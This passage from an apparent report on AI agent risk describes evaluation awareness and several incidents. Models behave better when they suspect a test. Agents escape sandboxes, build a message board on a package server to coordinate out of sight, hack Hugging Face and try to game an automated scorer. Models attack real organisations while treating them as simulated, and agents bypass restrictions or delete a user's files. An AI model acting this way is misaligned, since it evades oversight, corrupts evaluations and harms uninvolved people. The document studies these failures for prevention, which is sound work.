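A rate of 96% does not by itself show that the model can tell a test from real work, because a model whose reasoning raised the question in every run, live or not, would score 100%. Comparing tests with real use is more informative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) does this for six models at OpenAI, using a test of whether agents respect warnings and comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning referred to being in an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

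All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the drop. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought they had to resist prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attempt to control an agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads, so a model expecting it could easily mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it.

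Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

Other results point the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Telling the models in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because the added line mentioned behaviour, it may have revealed the test's objective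 as well as the fact that it was a test, which would fit what Hsu and Arnesen found. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk given that year by Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research, had already reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour.

A hypothetical model shows how this distorts test results. Suppose it classifies 80% of test runs and 10% of live runs as likely tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of the runs it classifies this way and in 2% of the others. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.5% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%), but the rate in live use will be about 1.8% (0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2%). Running a hundred times as many tests would only measure the 0.5% more precisely. The rule of three has the same problem because it limits the failure rate only under test conditions. Teams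 cannot apply a standard correction either, because tests overstate the live failure rate for some combinations of model and test and understate it for others.

Researchers may also be undercounting how often models recognise tests, because many measurements rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing so. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

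Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

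Better product design will not stop a model from recognising tests. More realistic tests, including replays of real traffic, can help, but the benefit may not last. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that the next generation of models may recognise as artificial a setting that was realistic enough for the last, and that inconsistent tool results can spoil even a simulation based on real conversations. Much design-stage analysis avoids this problem because it does not involve a model. For example, a token's permission to delete a production volume is the same whether or not the agent recognises a test.

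### Changes after approval

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, points out that even a flawless evaluation before deployment covers the system only as it was at the time. If a team later adds one tool to the agent with 12 tools and eight steps, the number of possible sequences rises from about 430 million to about 816 million. Nearly half of these sequences use the new tool, so no earlier test could have included them.

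Small changes to an agent can greatly change its behavior. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. In Claude Code, removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised the share of runs in which the agent went beyond the request from 0% to 17.1%. Changing the model in the same product moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. A team that replaces its model therefore cannot assume that its old test results still hold. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, it needs another 30,000 runs without a failure.

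A system can start to fail even when the team changes nothing. Shah and colleagues traced 21.9% of the faults they studied to dependency drift, in which outside software changes and no longer works with the system that relies on it. OpenAI notes that the ways people use AI have also shifted significantly in the past few years, so older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current traffic. Even permissions that no one edits can have new consequences. The PocketOS token, for example, posed a different danger once an agent could read the file that contained it.

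Even a thorough initial analysis cannot cover changes that nobody has decided on yet. A team can decide at the design stage which changes, such as a new model or wider permissions, will require a new analysis, and it can keep the software it controls at fixed versions. Changes in how the agent is used are harder to catch this way because they may happen without any decision by the team, so nothing prompts anyone to revisit the analysis.

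## How deadlines, costs and unclear ownership postpone risk work

Better tests do not help when somebody has found a fault and left it in place, as with the missing safeguard that a Railway employee described eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In four interview studies from 2026, people who build and use agents explained how this happens in ordinary product work. Often the fix would take time that the team has promised to other work, or the fault is in another team's component.

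### What developers at IBM reported

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had built agents for users. Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about their product and rated how relevant various agent risks were to it. The interviewers then picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them by importance and explain the order.

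The developer then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer added any controls meant to prevent each cause or limit each consequence. Lee and colleagues counted how many people raised each theme, so if nine people mentioned a problem, the other 26 did not necessarily disagree.

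Developers were most aware of risks that could stop the product from working. Nineteen talked about inaccurate output, which gets worse when errors build up over several steps, and 16 talked about actions nobody could explain or trace. The developers paid much less attention to harms outside the product, such as lost jobs. Nine said they had little guidance on agent risks and had to rely on their own judgment. One complained that few senior colleagues had built agents and that "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". Eight said hype made it hard to tell which risks were real. These teams could easily miss a failure because nobody had thought of it.

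Other obstacles arose after developers knew about a risk. The most common was the engineering work, which 22 of the 35 developers mentioned. Someone has to write each control and maintain it as new attacks appear. Twelve worried that controls would make the agent less useful. Ten said that risk work competed with business priorities, and nine said they were short of time, especially when models or products changed faster than they could evaluate new safeguards.

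Fifteen developers described risks in components that other teams had built, or risks they considered outside their role. An engineer on a banking product took responsibility for making the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but regarded whatever remained as the organisation's problem. Another developer's customer-support agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The team that owned the tool did not prioritise fixing it, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

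In the ranking exercise, developers tended to prioritize risks they did not yet know how to reduce, and to rank a risk lower if the fix looked straightforward. That is a reasonable way to direct research, but it can delay easy fixes. Adding Railway's missing safeguard may have been one of these, since the company did it within days of the PocketOS incident.

Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on agent risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board and its own governance software, so the sample probably leans towards teams that pay attention to risk. Less experienced teams may postpone more risk work. The study cannot show how much more, or which postponed risks later caused harm.

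### When teams consider risks

Teams that build coding agents often plan their tests early but add safeguards late. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations and a later survey of 80 others who build agents for software engineering. The study found that teams increasingly define an evaluation near the start and use it to guide development. These evaluations mainly measure how well the agent does its task. Some teams put off safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the danger. One participant said, "we run with our eyes closed and deal with problems when they occur".

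Two participants gave examples of such problems. An agent in live use was not allowed to broadcast messages, but it spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass the restriction. In another case, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

Checking the work afterwards is also becoming harder. One participant said a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up on reading them. Another knew there was a "landmine" in AI-written code but felt obliged to keep moving.

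Developers who use agents also do much of their checking late. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the company where the researchers worked. Some developers set limits before giving an agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Those who set limits based them on failures they had imagined or already met, so the limits offer little protection against other failures.

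The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing its output afterwards, often with shortcuts such as treating a passed test as proof that the code was correct. Reviewing afterwards can work well for undeployed code changes, but it cannot undo a deletion. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring seem less necessary. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so the findings may not reflect how people supervise them today.

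Some companies consider the risks first and then keep the agent out of production. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about barriers to deployment, and four kept coming up:

- The information an agent needs is scattered across too many sources, or there is too much for it to use at once.
- Models do poorly on a company's own programming languages, terms and hardware.
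- Confidentiality rules limit which data the agent can use.
- The agent's output varies, and automated checks cannot establish that it does what the company intended.

At four of the companies, experiments with agents were more advanced than anything in regular use. One, a safety-regulated company, had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions and draw up a table of requirements. It could not use the system for safety work because it could not document the limits of the system's behaviour.

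This regulated company and the team that ran with its eyes closed both knew that agents could fail, but the company had to show that the system was acceptable before using it, while someone in the other team would have had to make the case for slowing down. All of this evidence comes from interviews, and none of the four studies compared incident rates, so they do not show how much harm the stricter approach prevents.

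### Why prevention earns so little credit

Postponing a fix can make sense for the manager who decides, even when it is bad for the company. Suppose a fix costs $20,000 in engineers' time and removes a 5% yearly chance of an incident that would cost $1 million. The fix saves an average of $50,000 a year, so the company should pay for it. But in 95% of years, no incident would have happened anyway, so a manager who pays for the fix will usually see no benefit from it. Postponing it will usually let the manager ship sooner, with no visible harm.

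If the manager postpones the fix for ten years, there is still about a 60% chance of no incident in that time (0.95¹⁰). But if the product has 20 independent faults like this, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though each decision to wait looked fairly safe on its own.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen case studies, from industries including chemicals, semiconductors and telecommunications, to explain why companies neglect improvements that would pay for themselves. In the paper's model, output depends on how many hours people work and how capable the process is. The process becomes less capable unless people spend time maintaining and improving it.

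When a team cuts maintenance, output rises immediately because people have more hours for production, but capability declines later. Extra maintenance reduces output at first and improves capability later. A manager who judges by the first few weeks will therefore prefer the cut.

Managers can also learn the wrong lesson when pressure raises output. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager puts pressure on staff and gets the equivalent of six more productive hours per person each week. Two come from cutting breaks and other idle time, and four from skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the total, concludes that people had been slacking, and applies more pressure next time. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects, and those people may then favour others like themselves.

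Work on agent safety can be just as hard to see. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study said that people spend a lot of time building realistic test environments, but "that effort is not visible" because the result is only a dataset and a score. Managers may also learn less from experience than they would in a factory, because a neglected pump will eventually break, while a rare agent failure may not happen for years, if at all.

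### Four remedies

A company can address these obstacles by changing who decides and what they must decide.

| Obstacle | Remedy | What the company has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is in another team's component or outside the developer's role | A named owner for each risk | Who must get it fixed or formally accept it, and by what date |
| Developers have no guidance on agent risks | Written release criteria | Which tests the agent must pass, and with what results |
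| Engineers lack time, and controls cost too much of it | Protected time | Who will work on known risks, and what they will stop doing meanwhile |
| Business priorities come first | Authority to stop a launch | Who can refuse, and who can overrule them |

The owner should be a person, because a team can own a component without caring much about the risk it creates for others. In the customer-support case at IBM, the team responsible for the tool had little reason to fix it quickly. A better owner would have been someone on the team whose agent depended on the tool, with the power to stop using it if no fix arrived.

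A release criterion needs to be specific enough for the agent to fail it. To test for the PocketOS failure, a team could plant a stronger credential in a copy of the system and require 3,000 runs in which the agent never uses it. By the rule of three, passing would show with 95% confidence that the misuse rate is below about 0.1% under those test conditions. The team should set this requirement before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to relax it as the launch date approaches.

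The person who can stop a launch also needs to be able to do so under pressure to release. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that the company had recently cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing. If so, somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop a launch and used it. But nobody can see what the cancelled model would have done after release, so people may get little credit for stopping a launch even when they are right to do so.

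Protected time has the strongest outcome evidence of the four, although that evidence comes from chemical plants and an oil refinery. In the early 1990s, the chemical company Du Pont ran workshops in which staff played a simulation of a plant and saw that planned maintenance first raises costs and then lowers them. Teams then made improvements at their own plants. Repenning and Sterman report that in plants that had joined the program by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, compared with 5% in 23 similar plants that had not joined. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the first group and rose by 7% in the second.

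BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same workshops in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the simulation and continued. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their previous levels. Members of one team had known for eight years that the refinery was burning off butane and how to stop it. They stopped it in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

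These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of protected time. The programme also trained people and changed how they thought about maintenance, and the plants that joined early may have differed in other ways. At Lima, BP had announced that it would close the refinery, which gave the remaining staff another strong reason to improve it. Pumps also fail often enough for a plant to measure progress, whereas a team whose agents rarely cause incidents could do equally good work for years without being able to show it. None of these studies measured whether named owners, release criteria or stop authority reduce agent incidents.

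### Anthropic's measures in spring 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for good results during training. If an environment has a flaw, the model may earn the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking, and may then behave similarly elsewhere. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and faults appeared faster than staff could deal with them.

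In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and wrote a specification that environments and rewards now have to meet. Meanwhile, the owner of each environment had time to test and repair it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and receive a new certification before another training run could use it.

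In the same month, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. A member of Du Pont's team had predicted that managers would take people off the work once the number of faults fell, and that the faults would then return. Exit criteria help with this problem. Company-wide cost cuts did later weaken the Du Pont programme.

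The 10% figure shows that the freeze found many faults, but not that it prevented incidents. Anthropic only suspects that its investment in checking environments prevented more serious incidents. To test part of this idea, it trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were flawed. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but it cannot show how much the freeze reduced that danger, because Anthropic did not train a comparable model on the environments from before the freeze.

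The measures also had gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The strict criteria covered only part of the work, and the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during those evaluations.

### The case against gates

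A gate is a point at which a project must meet set conditions before it can continue. The most obvious objection to gates is that they delay harmless releases along with dangerous ones, and can also delay a release that fixes a known fault. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that companies trusted human review but that it was becoming a bottleneck as agents produced more output. One safety-regulated company required two people for each code review, which may catch more errors but takes time the reviewers could spend on other risks.

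Teams can reduce review work by requiring approval only for riskier changes. A change to the wording of an agent's replies could go through automatically, while new permission to delete data would need a named person's approval. But someone has to judge correctly which changes are risky, and even a small wording change in an agent's instructions can alter what it does.

Teams can also complete the paperwork for a review gate without examining the work closely. Repenning and Sterman describe a company that spent millions on a new product development process with formal reviews at each stage, but also expected engineers to increase output by 50% in two years. The engineers had too little time to learn the new tools, and some worked around the process to meet their due dates. One engineer thought the process was good but had not yet worked on a project that used it.

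At another company, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". They exaggerated their progress and hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would be discovered first and give them time to catch up. The review made known defects harder to find because it gave engineers a reason to hide them.

A gate is therefore likely to work badly if the launch date is fixed and people get into trouble for reporting defects. The company would need to delay the launch when a serious fault appears and make it safe to report one, rather than add more forms. It could also ask someone outside the team to recheck a random sample of approved releases and dismissed warnings to estimate how often the gate lets real faults through.

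## Two laboratory incidents, from first warning to discovery

People with the authority to stop a run also have to recognise when to stop it. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI saw agents misusing an internal server during a test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents in another round of the same test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At Anthropic, nobody noticed until July that models had attacked real organisations several times since January, in tests that the company believed were sealed off from the internet.

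Both incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a target so the laboratory can measure its abilities. The laboratories had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so they relied on isolating the tests.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, usually with no direct route to the internet. Agents fetched the software packages they needed from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents shared one login for this server and could write files to it, so agents in separate sandboxes could read what others had left there. The July runs used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to exploit a particular weakness in a program.

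The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The last column lists only what OpenAI says people noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the earliest known case | Nobody on record |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the server and fails | Nobody on record |
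| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other requests on the server, which becomes a message board | Nobody on record |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server | Nobody until 5 July |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and see the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
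| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity | Responders find the unauthorised administrator account and take the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations on a rebuilt server | Leaders of the incident response are unaware of the message board's significance |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and set up a new message board | Nobody on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
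| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | OpenAI does not connect the incident with its agents |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs | Responders link the alert to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies see the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | The public |

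The early attempts came from agents with tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open. Four days later, another agent lacked a data file and left a note on the server asking for it. Faults in the set-up had made some tasks impossible, which OpenAI had not intended.

ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

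The repairs in early July closed the routes that agents had used until then. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents found another through a weakness nobody had known about. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff discovered the connection to the break-in while investigating that attack. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source anyway. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

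OpenAI made the connection 73 days after the first known attempt to reach the internet, 55 days after the date given for the internal team's observation, and 23 days after the first alert.

### What the outside investigation covered

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

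OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigation provides little evidence about who should have reacted sooner. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover the events in May, the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. The investigators could not query the main model involved. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence of what its staff knew and when.

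### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and nine days after that disclosure Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the access open.

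| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Nothing |
| February | Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 took credentials without permission in internal use | A milder form of the behaviour |
| April | The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes reckless actions, including a search for credentials | A milder form of the behaviour |
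| From April | Three other models break into the systems of three organisations | Nothing |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all cybersecurity evaluations | Some runs may have had internet access |
| 24 July | The search identifies three incidents | Three of the four |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |
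| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | It attributes the incidents mainly to the test set-up |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | All four |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a revised diagnosis | It also finds fault with the models' behaviour |

In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter that company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. The model eventually recognised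 that the company was real and stopped.

The July search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used AI agents to search quickly, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR.

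Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but it depends partly on Claude's judgment. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

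### Why Anthropic revised its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models. The models had received false information about internet access, and their reasoning often described real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its most recent, had stopped without prompting.

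By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models themselves had two faults. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. The company also regretted that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several experiments led to the change. In one, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, however, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way in its reasoning only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

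Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. But with or without those signs, the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, so a mistaken belief cannot fully explain what it did. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

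The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped later in some of the others.

In an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected with its task. This supports the revised view because no misconfiguration was involved; AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began its attack in 83% of replays from one point in a transcript. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays, which suggests that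 the choice of model mattered a great deal.

The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic also gave its first diagnosis to Congress, saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. The misconfiguration still matters, since Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But a company that accepted only the July explanation could have fixed the network without addressing the models' behaviour.

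METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR reports from the autumn concern Anthropic, but neither contains those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

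### Sorting the missed opportunities

The 27 June alert is the clearest case of people noticing a problem and not acting on it. Responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking skills, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights the day before.

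The internal team's observation in late May probably belongs in the same category, but OpenAI does not say what the team did or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how the agents were communicating, although their responders had described it a week earlier. As with the Railway employee's forum reply, someone in the organisation had the information, but there is no sign it reached the people who could have used it.

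When OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, it had blocked the known routes and removed the shared login from new runs, but the impossible tasks remained. The main model had also been trained during the period when agents had a message board and internet access. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, and it describes no earlier trial of whether they would look for another way out. People at the company already knew about this kind of failure, so this was mainly a failure to test for it.

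Anthropic's open connection was also a known risk. The company knew that the tests had to be isolated and told the models that they were, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked properly. Trying to connect to an outside address from every machine in the test, including the targets, would probably have revealed the mistake.

Reading transcripts could have revealed it later, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them after an evaluation. The July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶).

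The failure was much more common when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, using a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A few such runs before release could have exposed the behaviour, if somebody had thought of the exercise.

Apparently nobody had, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had imagined before May that isolated agents would use a package server as a message board. The weaknesses the agents exploited in Artifactory were also unknown, so no list of failure modes could have named them. Design reviewers could still have asked what would happen if the server had some weakness, because it was one of the few things that connected the sandboxes to anything else.

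### Were the incidents foreseeable?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. All three were in its records by mid-May. By 27 June, people at the company had also seen agents communicating and working their way around the network. Another escape attempt was therefore foreseeable when the evaluations resumed, but the records give much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company.

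On 13 May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and on 26 May other agents used such credentials to set up a relay on the site. These details look more telling now than they would have then, because Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack. But OpenAI found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to that attack, and it doesn't name anyone who saw the credentials being used at the time.

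The on-call staff's decision is also hard to judge, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts they had received or how many were harmless. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so the estimate does not show what a system designed in June would have caught.

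Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Yet it had described both underlying faults in earlier system cards. Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical in a simulated business, then found reasons to do it anyway.

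These descriptions show that Anthropic knew of the general behaviour, but not that it could have predicted the form or severity of the attacks. System cards describe many kinds of unwanted behaviour, and a reader in April could not easily have told which would matter most. Finding the open connection, by contrast, required no prediction about the models.

The January transcript is the best evidence that Anthropic could have prevented the later incidents. It recorded an open connection in one of Irregular's tests and a model that would use it against real targets. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that in February the company rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". At the time, the company did not know that an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems.

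### What carries over to product teams

Most product teams neither ask their agents to break into computers nor switch off the model's safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent will misbehave.

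However, much of the behaviour started in a common situation, when an agent could not finish its task in the intended way and looked for another way. The agent at PocketOS did the same when its login details failed. A product team can test for this by giving its agent an impossible task and watching what it tries.

Giving a model a way to end a task may help, especially if the option is available early. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. When the replays started at the point where the model found that its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. When they started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

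Instructions about limits also became less effective as the model kept working. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it immediately before its next action which systems were in scope, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Teams whose agents work for hours should therefore not rely on a rule stated once at the start.

Teams also can't rely on the people affected to tell them about a failure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but neither of the organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. Anthropic could find the January incident seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts. A small team can keep its agents' logs too, and will have far fewer to read.

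## Threat modelling and premortems before building

A team can look for weak points such as OpenAI's shared package server before it builds anything. In threat modelling, people describe a system, list what could go wrong or be attacked, and choose a response to each item. In a premortem, they assume the project has already failed and write down why. Both practices mainly address failures that nobody has thought of yet. The available studies measured how many problems people listed, how good the lists were, or how confident people felt afterwards, but not whether the finished systems had fewer incidents.

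### Four questions and a drawing

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) summarises the process in four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram. It shows the people and systems outside the team's control, the running programs, and the places where data is stored, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The team also writes down its assumptions, for example that all connections are encrypted.

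For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a method from Microsoft named after six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be another user or program
- tampering with data or software
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining more access than one should have

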